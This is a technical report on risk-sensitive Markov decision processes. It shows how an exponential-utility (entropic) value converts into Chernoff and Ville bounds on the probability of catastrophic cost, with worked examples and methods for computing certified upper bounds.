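# Bounding the probability of catastrophic cost from an exponential-utility value

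## Accumulated cost, catastrophic levels and exponential utility

Exponential utility scores an uncertain total cost so that a very high total weighs far more than a moderately high one. Operations researchers and control engineers have used it since the early 1970s to plan for agents that act in steps with random outcomes. It reflects risk aversion, yet unlike most risk measures it lets a computer find the best plan by working backwards from the end of the run. The score is an expected value, but whoever has to approve such an agent usually wants to know the probability that the total cost will reach an unacceptable level. An exponential-utility score gives an upper bound on that probability, though the bound is sometimes very high.

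### An agent with a battery

The usual model for such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a step cost that the agent pays at every move. "Markov" refers to a restriction: the future depends only on the present state and action, however the agent came to be there. A policy is a rule that picks the agent's action from the state or, where stated, from the whole history. Once a policy is in place only chance remains, and each run produces a series of step costs g₁, g₂, …, g_T. Their sum is the accumulated cost:

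J = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T

The accumulated cost J is a random variable because two runs under the same policy can accumulate different costs. The catastrophic level c is the total that a run must almost never reach, and P(J ≥ c) is the exceedance probability.

For example, an uncrewed underwater vehicle might survey a stretch of seabed and then return to its dock. Its cost is the energy the trip requires, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). The survey takes 5 or 7 kWh with equal probability, depending on the current. At the last waypoint, the vehicle can return by one of two routes. A sheltered channel always takes 4 kWh. A strait takes 2 kWh with probability 0.9, and 7 kWh with probability 0.1, when the tide is against the vehicle. The battery holds 10 kWh, so the catastrophic level is c = 10. If the trip requires that much energy or more, the vehicle loses power under water and is lost.

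### What the expected cost leaves out

Classical planning minimises the expected value of J. The strait takes 2.5 kWh on average and the channel 4 kWh, so it always sends the vehicle through the strait. The expected total is then 8.5 kWh and the exceedance probability is 10%. A vehicle that used exactly 8.5 kWh on every trip would have the same expected cost and would never fail.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds*, found the same gap in historical flight data. Between Shreveport, Louisiana, and an airport in Puerto Rico, the itinerary with the lowest expected travel time averaged 12 hours 21 minutes but had an 8% chance of taking 22 hours. Another itinerary took less than 16 hours 19 minutes with 99% probability. They point out that the law of large numbers justifies using expectations for someone who repeats the trip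 many times, but does little for someone with one important meeting. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, give an everyday example in which walking can be better than waiting for the bus if you must not be late, even when the bus is faster on average.

Another option is to minimise P(J ≥ c) directly. In *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham (2014) consider expected cost inappropriate for high-stakes planning and credit this idea to Yu, Lin and Yan (1998). But the best choice at a given location can then depend on the cost already accumulated. At the vehicle's last waypoint, if the survey took 5 kWh, the channel brings the total to 9 and the vehicle is safe, while the strait risks a total of 12. If the survey took 7 kWh, the channel brings the total to 11 and the vehicle is certain to be lost, while the strait gets it home nine times in ten.

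A policy that takes the channel after a low-energy survey and the strait after a high-energy one has an exceedance probability of 5%. Its expected cost, 9.25 kWh, is higher than that of always taking the strait, but no rule based on location alone can match its exceedance probability. Always taking the strait gives 10%, and always taking the channel gives 50%.

Because of this dependence on past spending, the standard method, a Bellman recursion, doesn't work on the ordinary states. The recursion starts at the end and moves back, computing a single value for each state from the values of the states that can follow it. But the waypoint has no single exceedance probability, because the probability depends on how much energy has already been used. The remedy is to augment the state by pairing it with the cost so far. Haase and Kiefer build their analysis on this augmented state, and *More Risk-Sensitive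 Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2014) proves that for any continuous, increasing utility of the total cost, an optimal policy needs only those two pieces of information. However, the augmented model can be far larger than the original.

The objective also ignores any further cost once the total reaches the threshold. If the survey had taken 8 kWh, both ways home would have brought the total to 10 or more, and a planner that counted only exceedances would have had no reason to prefer a total of 10 to a total of 15. In *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*, Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) similarly criticise strategies that optimise quantiles, which are closely related to threshold probabilities, for becoming reckless after a series of misfortunes.

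### Exponential utility

The alternative goes back to *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972), which studies how to maximise the "certain equivalent" of an MDP's total reward, the sure amount that a decision-maker would accept in place of the gamble. The paper requires risk sensitivity to be constant. *Paper Note: Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024) explains this to mean that if every outcome of a gamble rises by the same amount, the certain equivalent must rise by that amount too. Only linear and exponential utilities have this property. Linear utility gives the ordinary expectation, so constant, nonzero risk sensitivity requires an exponential utility.

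The criterion spread quickly. Chapman and Smith (2021), in *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*, trace it through Jacobson's work of 1973 on linear systems with Gaussian noise to Whittle's extensions in the 1980s and 1990s. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Howard and Matheson also coined the term "risk-sensitive", which many authors now use as a synonym for this one criterion. (Not all do. The "risk-sensitive MDP" of Hou and colleagues is the threshold-probability problem.)

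For costs, the definitions are as follows. Choose a risk parameter λ > 0. The exponential moment is

M(λ) = E[exp(λJ)]

and the entropic value, also called entropic risk, is

ρ(λ) = (1/λ) ln M(λ).

Exponential-utility planning minimises M(λ), which is hard to interpret because it has no natural unit. Taking the logarithm of M(λ) and dividing by λ gives ρ(λ), which carries the same information but is in units of cost, here kWh. ρ(λ) is the sure cost that has the same exponential score as the gamble. The unit of λ is one over the unit of cost, so the same value of λ represents a different attitude to risk if someone switches from kilowatt-hours to watt-hours.

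Under the always-strait policy J is 7 or 9 with probability 0.45 each, and 12 or 14 with probability 0.05 each. At λ = 0.5,

M(0.5) = 0.45e^3.5 + 0.45e^4.5 + 0.05e^6 + 0.05e^7 ≈ 130.4

and ρ(0.5) = 2 ln 130.4 ≈ 9.74 kWh. The worst outcome has a probability of only 5%, yet its term is 54.8, or 42% of the sum. As λ grows that share rises, and ρ(λ) rises with it:

| λ (per kWh) | ρ(λ) | mean + λ × variance / 2 |
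|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.68 | 8.66 |
| 0.5 | 9.74 | 9.31 |
| 1 | 11.19 | 10.13 |
| 2 | 12.51 | 11.75 |
| 10 | 13.70 | 24.75 |

The last column comes from a Taylor expansion. For small λ, ln M(λ) is approximately λE[J] + λ²Var(J)/2, and dividing by λ gives

ρ(λ) ≈ E[J] + (λ/2) Var(J).

In the example, the mean is 8.5 and the variance is 3.25. As λ goes to 0, the variance term vanishes and ρ(λ) tends to the expected cost. The approximation is exact at every λ when J is Gaussian. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) mistakenly omits the factor of one half from the Gaussian formula. For other distributions, the approximation holds only near λ = 0. In the example, at λ = 10, it exceeds 14 kWh, the most the trip can use.

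As λ grows, ρ(λ) approaches the worst-case cost of 14. J never exceeds 14, so M(λ) is at most e^(14λ). It is also at least 0.05e^(14λ), the worst outcome's own term. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ puts ρ(λ) between 14 − (ln 20)/λ and 14, and the gap closes as λ grows. Moldovan and Abbeel prove both limits for any cost with an upper bound. The entropic value therefore moves from the mean to the worst case as λ increases.

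### Why exponentials permit a recursion

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Suppose the vehicle reaches the waypoint with y kWh already spent, and let G be the random cost of the way home. Then

E[exp(λ(y + G))] = exp(λy) × E[exp(λG)].

The factor exp(λy) is the same for the channel and the strait, so the planner only needs to compare e^(4λ) with 0.9e^(2λ) + 0.1e^(7λ). The strait has the lower value for λ below about 0.68 and the channel does above that, whether the survey took 5 kWh or 7. The planner can therefore give the waypoint a single number and work backward from it to the start, at each step multiplying by the exponential of that step's cost and averaging over the random outcomes. Bäuerle and Rieder obtain this result as a corollary of their general theorem, in which the extra component of the augmented state drops out when the utility is exponential. Chapman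 and Smith derive the recursion without introducing that component.

Marthe and colleagues proved that, for undiscounted totals over a finite number of steps, the mean and the exponential utilities are the only continuous measures of the total that a Bellman recursion can optimise exactly, apart from rescalings of these that rank policies the same way. One condition in their proof is that the best action must not depend on the reward already collected.

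Under that condition, no choice of λ will produce the 5% policy, because that policy reacts to the energy already spent. With λ below 0.68, the planner returns the always-strait policy, whose exceedance probability is 10%. With λ above 0.68, it returns the always-channel policy, whose worst case is much milder (11 kWh instead of 14) but whose exceedance probability is 50%. The more risk-averse setting makes the catastrophe five times as likely because exponential utility penalises large totals in general and does not depend on c.

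### Costs, rewards and signs

From here on, J is a cost and λ is positive. Much of the literature instead maximises a reward R, which is equivalent to minimising the cost J = −R. Reward papers usually define entropic risk as −(1/γ) ln E[exp(−γR)] with γ > 0. This equals −ρ(γ) for the cost J = −R, so maximising it minimises ρ(γ). The event R ≤ T, where T is a reward threshold, becomes J ≥ c with c = −T.

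Baier and colleagues use a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 5 with probability 1/4 each. At γ = 1 its entropic risk is 2.02, below the mean of 3, as expected for someone who dislikes uncertainty about a gain. If cost is the negative of reward, the mean is −3 and ρ(1) = −2.02, which is above the mean. The negative values cause no problem, because adding a constant to every total shifts ρ(λ) and c by the same amount.

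Papers label the risk parameter differently, so the formula is a more reliable guide than the label. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) minimises the expectation of exp(γ × cost) and calls positive γ risk-seeking. Bäuerle and Rieder call the same case risk-averse, which is correct because the penalty grows more than proportionally with cost. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards and a negative parameter β. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* (2024) use the same convention as this report, with θ in place of λ.

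| Work | Written for | Risk-averse case | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bäuerle and Rieder | costs | γ > 0 | λ = γ |
| Zhang and colleagues | costs | γ > 0, despite the label | λ = γ |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | costs | θ > 0 | λ = 1/θ |
| Chapman and Smith | costs | θ < 0 | λ = −θ/2 |
| Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz | rewards | γ > 0 | J = −R, λ = γ |
| Baier and colleagues | rewards | γ > 0, logarithm to base b | J = −R, λ = γ ln b |
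| Marthe, Bounan and colleagues | rewards | β < 0 | J = −R, λ = −β |

### From a score to a probability

Suppose an optimiser returns the always-strait policy and reports ρ(0.5) = 9.74 kWh. The owner's insurer instead wants an upper bound on P(J ≥ 10) that doesn't require knowing the full distribution of J. Computing that distribution is easy with four outcomes but can be infeasible in a model with a hundred thousand states.

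The planning literature left this gap open for decades. Moldovan and Abbeel observed in 2012 that earlier exponential-utility methods gave no guarantee about the probability of failure, and Marthe, Bounan and colleagues still describe a mismatch between the threshold probabilities that people find intuitive and the entropic values that planners can optimise. A much older result, Markov's inequality, connects the two. Applied to exp(λJ), it turns a value of M(λ) or ρ(λ) into an upper bound on P(J ≥ c).

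## Turning an exponential-utility value into a probability bound

The conversion takes a few lines of algebra. The only information it requires about the distribution of J is the value at a single λ, which must be finite.

### The derivation

Markov's inequality applies to any random variable X that is never negative. For any a > 0,

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] / a.

To prove this, let Y equal a when X ≥ a and 0 otherwise. Then Y never exceeds X, so a × P(X ≥ a) = E[Y] ≤ E[X].

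Now let X = exp(λJ), which is positive even when J is negative, and let a = exp(λc). Since λ is positive, exp(λx) increases with x, so J ≥ c exactly when exp(λJ) ≥ exp(λc). The two events are the same event, and therefore

P(J ≥ c) = P(exp(λJ) ≥ exp(λc)) ≤ E[exp(λJ)] / exp(λc) = exp(−λc) M(λ).

By the definition of the entropic value, M(λ) = exp(λρ(λ)). Substituting this gives the Chernoff bound:

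P(J ≥ c) ≤ B(λ) = exp(−λ(c − ρ(λ))).

The steps of the run can depend on one another in any way, because the argument uses only the total cost. Moldovan and Abbeel use this argument to prove their guarantee for the total cost of an MDP. This generality makes the bound loose. Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, note that Markov's inequality is exact only if X is always 0 or a. Since exp(λJ) is never 0, B(λ) overstates the exceedance probability unless every run costs exactly c.

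The Chernoff bound takes its name from Herman Chernoff's 1952 paper, but Chernoff attributed it to Herman Rubin. In *A Conversation with Herman Chernoff* (Bather, 1996), he recalled working hard to show that certain tail probabilities shrink exponentially before Rubin showed him a much easier proof of part of the result. Chernoff thought the argument too trivial to credit in the published paper and later regretted the omission.

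He also didn't know at the time that Harald Cramér had already studied the problem. In *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, Cramér (1938) found how fast the probability of an unusually large sum of independent random variables, such as an insurer's total claims, falls as the number of terms grows. His results require the exponential moment of a single term to be finite for risk parameters near zero. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) write in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* that both men mainly wanted to describe this rate for long sums, but Chernoff put more emphasis on the upper bound that holds for sums of any length.

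### A run of 1,000 steps

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 independent steps per run. Each step has a 0.001 probability of causing an incident. A step that causes an incident costs 1, and any other step costs 0. The catastrophic level is c = 10, and the expected total cost is 1.

Since the steps are independent, the exponential moment of the total is the product of the exponential moments of the steps. Computational Complexity's *Herman Chernoff (1923-2026)* (2026), a blog post written after Chernoff's death in July 2026, identifies this factorisation as the reason the bound falls exponentially for sums. At λ = 1 the calculation is:

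- One step: 0.999 × e⁰ + 0.001 × e¹ = 1.0017183
- Whole run: M(1) = 1.0017183^1000 ≈ 5.567
- Entropic value: ρ(1) = ln 5.567 ≈ 1.717
- Chernoff bound: B(1) = exp(−(10 − 1.717)) = exp(−8.283) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

At most about one run in 4,000 reaches the catastrophic level. Other values of λ give other bounds, all of them valid.

Markov's inequality applied directly to J gives only the loose bound E[J]/c = 1/10. A normal approximation with the same mean and variance as J puts the probability of reaching 10 at about 10⁻¹⁹, which is far too low. Cramér worried about this problem in insurance, where he needed to know how large the approximation's error could be.

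### Reading the bound

The difference c − ρ(λ) is a safety margin in units of cost. Multiplying it by λ gives a dimensionless number, and the bound is e raised to the negative of that number. In the 1,000-step run, the margin is 8.283, and each additional unit would divide the bound by e, about 2.7.

The underwater vehicle has a much smaller margin. For the always-strait policy, ρ(0.5) = 9.74 kWh and c = 10 kWh, so the margin is 0.26 kWh and the bound is exp(−0.5 × 0.26) ≈ 0.88. The owner can use this bound to assure the insurer only that the vehicle is lost on at most 88% of trips, although the actual figure is 10%.

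At λ = 1, the same policy has an entropic value of 11.19 kWh, which is above the catastrophic level c. The formula then gives a bound of 3.3, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound is uninformative whenever the entropic value is at or above c. This isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely, since raising λ from 0.5 to 1 changes the policy's entropic value but not its exceedance probability. But ρ(λ) is never below the expected cost, so if the expected cost is at or above c, no choice of λ gives a bound below 1.

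### The cost level certified at a given probability

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues describe a farmer who could ask for the chance of harvesting less than two tons, or instead for the harvest that she can count on with 90% confidence. The Chernoff bound answers both kinds of question. To answer the second kind for costs, fix an acceptable probability δ and look for the level x at which the bound equals δ:

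exp(−λ(x − ρ(λ))) = δ

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives

x = ρ(λ) + ln(1/δ)/λ,

and the total cost reaches x with probability at most δ. In the 1,000-step run at λ = 1:

| δ | Certified level |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 6.32 |
| 10⁻³ | 8.62 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10.93 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 15.53 |

Making δ ten times smaller raises the level by ln(10)/λ, which is 2.3 here. Because this agent's costs are whole numbers, the first row means it has 7 or more incidents in at most 1% of runs. The level in the third row is above 10, so an owner who needs a probability bound of 10⁻⁴ at c = 10 can't get it with this value of λ.

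A third arrangement of the formula is convenient for setting requirements. The bound is at most δ whenever

ρ(λ) ≤ c − ln(1/δ)/λ.

With c = 10, δ = 10⁻³ and λ = 1, any policy with an entropic value of 3.09 or less passes.

Moldovan and Abbeel call the smallest certified level over all λ the Chernoff functional. Ahmadi-Javid introduced the same quantity in 2012 as the entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR. *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods* (2022) applies the certified level to the error that remains after running an optimisation algorithm, so the level is the accuracy that the algorithm achieves with a given confidence.

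Papers use different conventions for the subscript of EVaR. For a tail probability of 1%, *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) uses 0.01, whereas *Entropic Value-at-Risk parity for tempered stable returns* (2026), on investment portfolios, uses 0.99. Entering 0.99 as δ gives a level that the cost may reach in up to 99% of runs.

### Which policy the value covers

The bound holds for the distribution of J used to compute M(λ), which depends on the policy. A planner normally reports the minimum of M(λ) over all policies, so the resulting bound holds for the policy that attains the minimum. Every other policy has an exponential moment at least as large, so the reported bound may be too low for those policies.

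Suppose the agent in the 1,000-step run can also hurry, which raises the probability of an incident from 0.001 to 0.005 per step. The planner compares the two ways of working, picks the careful one and reports ρ(1) = 1.717, with its bound of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. If the operator then lets the agent hurry, about 3% of runs will reach the catastrophic level, more than 100 times the reported bound.

The maximum of M(λ) over policies gives a bound that holds for every policy. For the hurried agent, each step contributes a factor of 1 + 0.005(e − 1) ≈ 1.00859, so M(1) = 1.00859^1000 and ρ(1) ≈ 8.555. The bound is exp(−1.445) ≈ 0.24. It also holds for an agent that switches between careful and hurried work for any reason, including the number of incidents so far, because no step can multiply the exponential moment by more than 1.00859. A verifier who doesn't know which policy the agent will follow needs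 this maximum. If the policy is known but isn't the planner's optimum, the verifier can run the same recursion with that policy's actions to get its value.

The minimum is still useful for choosing a policy. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues use it to bound the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve. The bound applies to an actual agent only if the agent follows the minimising policy.

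Some models include an opponent or an unpredictable environment whose policy, unlike the agent's, the designer does not control. Baier and colleagues study such games and ask whether the agent has a strategy that keeps its entropic risk, defined for rewards, at or above a number t against every strategy of the opponent. If the agent plays such a strategy, the probability that the total reward is T or less is at most exp(−γ(t − T)) (with logarithms to base e), whatever the opponent does.

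### Discounted totals

Many planners discount, which means that they count later costs for less. With a discount factor d between 0 and 1, they work with

D = g₁ + d g₂ + d² g₃ + …

in place of J. If costs are never negative, D is never larger than J. Some runs therefore reach c in J but not in D, and a bound on P(D ≥ c) doesn't cover them.

With d = 0.99, the hurried agent's discounted total D has an entropic value of only 0.66 at λ = 1, so the conversion bounds P(D ≥ 10) by 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. This bound is correct for the discounted total, but incidents count in full for the owner whenever they happen, and about 3% of runs have 10 or more.

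A discounted value can sometimes still give a useful bound if the catastrophic level is lowered. In a run of T steps with nonnegative costs, the smallest weight is d^(T−1), so J ≥ c implies D ≥ d^(T−1) c. Over 20 steps with d = 0.99, this lowers the level from 10 to 8.26, which may be acceptable. Over 1,000 steps it lowers the level to 0.0004, so the planner has to recompute the value without discounting.

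Moldovan and Abbeel point out two ways to introduce discounting, which agree for expected costs but can differ once risk matters. The planner can shrink later costs, as above, or keep them at full size and give the run a fixed probability of ending after each step. For the careful agent with d = 0.99 (a 1% chance of ending after each step), both versions have an expected cost of 0.1. At λ = 1, the entropic value is 0.13 with shrinking costs and 0.19 with random endings. The version with random endings adds up costs at full size, so its bound is usable if the agent's runs actually end that way.

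Discounting also affects which policy the planner returns. The cost of step t enters the calculation as exp(λ d^(t−1) g_t), so the planner in effect applies a risk parameter that shrinks as the run goes on. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an example from Jaquette (1976) in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses between two gambles, with mean rewards of 2 and 1.4. The optimal policy takes the gamble with the lower mean once and the gamble with the higher mean every time after that. Such a policy is cautious only early on, which is a poor fit for a catastrophic level that counts every cost equally. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also distinguish the entropic value of a discounted total from the nested entropic value, which a planner gets by applying entropic risk at every step of a discounted recursion. The conversion to a probability bound doesn't directly apply to the nested value.

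### Final and running totals

The derivation bounds the probability that the total cost is at least c when the run ends. If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so it reaches or exceeds c during the run if and only if the final total is at least c. The same bound then applies to the probability of reaching or exceeding c at any point in the run.

Negative step costs break this equivalence. A vehicle that recharges halfway through its trip can finish with low net energy use, but it can also run out of power before it reaches the charger.

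Suppose a trading agent starts with a balance of 10 and makes 1,000 independent trades, each of which loses 1 with probability 0.3 and gains 1 with probability 0.7. The agent is ruined if its running loss ever reaches 10. At λ = 0.5, the exponential moment of one trade is 0.3e^0.5 + 0.7e^−0.5 ≈ 0.919. Raising this to the power of 1,000 and multiplying by exp(−5) gives a bound of about 10⁻³⁹ on the probability that the final net loss J is 10 or more. The probability that the running loss reaches 10 at some point during the trades is much higher, about (3/7)^10, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁴.

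Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, covers this case. It applies to a nonnegative supermartingale, a random process that is never negative and whose expected next value, given everything so far, is at most its present value. If the process starts at L₀, the probability that it ever reaches a is at most L₀/a. If the process is stopped when it first reaches a, its expected value is still at most L₀, so the bound follows from Markov's inequality. Howard and colleagues describe the result as an extension of Markov's inequality that holds uniformly over time.

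Let J_t be the net loss after t trades. Each trade multiplies exp(0.5 J_t) by 0.919 in expectation, so this process is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, the running loss reaches 10 with probability at most exp(−5), or 0.7%, however long the agent keeps trading. This bound rightly omits the extremely small factor 0.919^1000, because the loss is most likely to reach 10 early in the run. Replacing 0.5 with λ = ln(7/3), where the expected factor per trade is exactly 1, gives a bound of (3/7)^10.

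When steps are independent, a simple general rule is to replace M(λ) with the largest exponential moment of the running total after any step, or with 1 if all these moments are smaller. This follows from Ville's inequality because exp(λJ_t) divided by its expectation is a martingale that starts at 1. Howard and colleagues apply the same idea much more widely, offsetting the growth of the exponential so that Ville's inequality applies. In an MDP, the next cost depends on the state, so the offset generally has to depend on it too.

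Sometimes the ordinary bound is enough even with negative costs. If the expected cost of the next step is at least zero whatever has happened so far, exp(λJ_t) never falls in expectation, and Doob's maximal inequality gives

P(J_t ≥ c at some step t) ≤ exp(−λc) M(λ),

with M(λ) taken at the end of the run. The trading agent fails this condition because it expects to gain 0.4 on every trade.

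## Computing an exponential value that errs on the safe side

Certifying a Chernoff bound requires a value of M(λ) that is at or above the true value. An estimate that is 20% too high makes the bound 20% too high but still valid, while an estimate that is too low may make the bound false. Standard planning methods often approach the true value from below, because small errors in either direction are tolerable when the goal is only to find a good policy.

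### Runs with a fixed number of steps

Suppose that a run lasts T steps and that λ is fixed. Let W_k(s) be the exponential moment of the cost still to come when the agent is in state s with k steps left. With no steps left there is no cost to come, so W_0(s) = 1. If the policy takes action a in state s, then

W_k(s) = Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(λ g(s, a, s′)) W_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and g(s, a, s′) is the step cost. The value at the starting state with T steps left is M(λ). This is the exponential Bellman equation.

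Minimizing the value over actions, in every state and at every step, gives the minimum of M(λ) over policies, and maximizing it gives the maximum.

For example, suppose a pump is either sound or worn. A sound pump costs nothing to run for a step and becomes worn with probability 0.1. The operator of a worn pump can run it for a step at a cost of 2, which leaves it worn, or repair it at a cost of 3, which makes it sound for the next step. Let λ = ln 2, so that each unit of cost doubles the exponential. Running a worn pump then multiplies the exponential by 4, and repairing it multiplies the exponential by 8.

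| Steps left | Sound | Worn, run | Worn, repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.97 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 × 1.3 = 10.4 |

Each row uses the smaller of the two "worn" values from the row above. The best policy repairs a worn pump unless only one step is left. Over three steps from a sound start it has M = 1.97, which bounds the probability of a total cost of 5 or more by 1.97/2⁵, or 6.2%. (The true probability is zero, because this policy never spends more than 3.)

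Using the larger value in each row instead gives a result of 4.73 and a bound of 14.8%. This bound holds even for an operator who runs a worn pump for one step and then repairs it on the last step, when the repair is useless. That operator spends 5 in 10% of runs.

Computing the exponential value takes the same amount of work as computing the expected cost. With S states, A actions and T steps, the recursion takes at most T × S² × A multiplications, and far fewer if each action leads to only a few next states. A model with 100,000 states, 5 actions, 10 possible next states per action and 1,000 steps needs about five billion multiplications.

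### Overflow and rounding

Ordinary double-precision numbers end at about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, or e^709, so a run with λJ above 709 overflows. The remedy is to carry the entropic value from step to step instead of the exponential moment:

V_k(s) = (1/λ) ln Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(λx(s′)), with x(s′) = g(s, a, s′) + V_{k−1}(s′).

If m is the largest x(s′) among the possible next states, the program can compute this as

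V_k(s) = m + (1/λ) ln Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(λ(x(s′) − m)).

No exponent is now positive, so nothing overflows. Very small terms may still round down to zero, which makes the result slightly too low.

Baier and colleagues track such errors by noting that an error of ε in the entropic value corresponds to an error factor of exp(λε) in the exponential moment. The Chernoff bound changes by the same factor, so an error of one part in a billion in M(λ) changes the bound by one part in a billion. To ensure that the computed bound is not too low, the verifier can run the original recursion and round every operation upwards, including the exponentials. Because the recursion only adds and multiplies nonnegative numbers, the result is an upper bound.

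### Runs of random length

Many agents run until they finish a task. Take a patrol robot that pays 1 per step and stops with probability 0.01 after each step, so that its average cost is 100. After the first step it has either stopped or is back where it began, and so

M = 0.01e^λ + 0.99e^λ M, which gives M = 0.01e^λ / (1 − 0.99e^λ).

This holds only when 0.99e^λ is below 1, which means λ must be below −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01005. Each extra step multiplies the probability of a run of n steps by 0.99 and multiplies exp(λn) by e^λ. If the product of these two factors is at least 1, the expectation is infinite.

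| λ | M(λ) | ρ(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.00 | 138 |
| 0.009 | 9.61 | 251 |
| 0.010 | 201 | 530 |
| 0.011 | infinite | infinite |

At λ = 0.011 the formula returns −10.6, which can't be the expectation of a positive quantity.

With more states, a matrix takes the place of the number 0.99e^λ. For a fixed policy, let B be the matrix with entries P(s′|s) exp(λg) for steps from one state to another within the run, and let b(s) be the sum of the same weights over steps that end the run. Then W = b + BW, and substituting this equation into itself gives

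W = b + Bb + B²b + …

The series converges if the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. In that case W = (I − B)⁻¹b. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) proves that in a transient MDP, where every policy that depends only on the current state eventually ends the run, the values are finite only if the spectral radius is below 1.

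Su and colleagues also show that if the best achievable values are finite, one deterministic policy attains them using only the current state. Unlike the pump operator's policy, it doesn't need to know how many steps are left. The result allows both positive and negative rewards, whereas earlier work on exponential utility without discounting required all rewards to have the same sign. The usual convergence proof for planning algorithms fails here because an update can enlarge the difference between two value functions. Su and colleagues instead show that when the values are finite, updates shrink these differences if each state is given a suitable weight.

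The paper adapts the three standard planning methods: value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming. Policy iteration has to start from a policy with a finite value, and the paper reports no known practical way to find one.

### Why a stopped iteration is not a certificate

Value iteration starts from a guess and applies the recursion until the values settle. If the guess is 1 in every state, the value after k rounds is the exponential moment of the total cost of the first k steps. With nonnegative costs, this value never decreases as k grows, so it approaches M(λ) from below.

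Suppose the robot's catastrophic level is 500 and its owner picks λ = 0.02. After 100 rounds the value is 4.44, which would give a bound of exp(−10) × 4.44 ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. The true exceedance probability is 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or 0.66%, which is 33 times the supposed bound. The bound fails because 4.44 covers only the first 100 steps, in which the robot's total cost can't reach 500. Over the whole run, M(0.02) is infinite.

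It is also unsafe to stop when the values barely change from one round to the next. At λ = 0.01, the value after 100 rounds is 2.00 and the next round adds only 0.01, yet M(0.01) is 201.

Su and colleagues start value iteration from 0, which leaves out every run that hasn't ended within k steps and so approaches M(λ) from below, even if some costs are negative. Their linear program, written for costs, maximizes W subject to W ≤ b + BW for every action. Its exact solution is the minimum of M(λ) over policies, but any other point that satisfies the constraints is too low in some states and at most equal to the minimum in the rest. A solver that stops early therefore errs in the unsafe direction.

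### Proving an upper bound

Reversing the inequality solves the problem. Suppose a function W is nonnegative, is at least 1 when the run ends, and satisfies

W(s) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(λg(s, a, s′)) W(s′)

in every other state s for the action a that the policy takes there. If the run ends with probability 1, then M(λ) ≤ W(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

To prove this, let S_t be the state after t steps and J_t the cost so far. Define

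L_t = exp(λJ_t) W(S_t)

and hold it constant once the run has ended. Given everything that has happened up to step t, the expected value of L_{t+1} is exp(λJ_t) times the right-hand side of the inequality, and so it is at most L_t. L_t is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, and its expected value never exceeds its starting value W(s₀). In a run that has ended by step t, L_t is at least exp(λJ), because W is at least 1 at the end. In every other run L_t is at least 0. The runs that have ended by step t thus contribute at most W(s₀) to M(λ). As t increases these come to include all runs, apart from a set of probability zero, so M(λ) ≤ W(s₀).

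Such a W is an exponential supermartingale in this report's sense. For the robot it is a single number w with

w ≥ 0.99e^λ w + 0.01e^λ.

At λ = 0.008 the true value is 4.92. The number 5 passes because the right-hand side is then 4.9998, while 4.9 fails. At λ = 0.02 the right-hand side is 1.01w + 0.0102, which is larger than w for every positive w, so no positive number passes. The check therefore can't certify a finite value where the true one is infinite.

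One way to find W for a larger model is to solve W = b + BW + η, where η is a small positive number added in every state. The exact solution satisfies the inequality by a margin of η, which leaves room for numerical error. The verifier then checks, with upward rounding, that the computed W is nonnegative and satisfies the inequality in every state. Nonnegativity matters because the equations can have a solution even when M(λ) is infinite, as with the −10.6 above. The check takes one pass through the model and doesn't depend on how the planner found W, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the planner's software.

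If the inequality holds for every action in every state, W bounds the exponential moment of every policy under which the run ends, including policies that use the history. If it holds for at least one action in each state, W bounds the exponential moment of the policy that takes those actions, provided that the run ends.

The same function W can also bound the probability that the running total ever reaches c when some costs are negative. If W is at least 1 in every state, L_t is never below exp(λJ_t), so by Ville's inequality this probability is at most exp(−λc) W(s₀), even if the run never ends. W provides the state-dependent offset that a running total in an MDP requires.

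### Programs and continuous systems

The proof doesn't require a finite number of states. *Concentration-Bound Analysis for Probabilistic Programs and Probabilistic Recurrence Relations* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applies it to programs that make random choices, with running time as the cost. One example is a loop that runs while x ≥ 0, and each pass lowers x by 1 with probability 0.75 or raises it by 1 with probability 0.25. The loop has infinitely many possible states, but a formula can cover them all.

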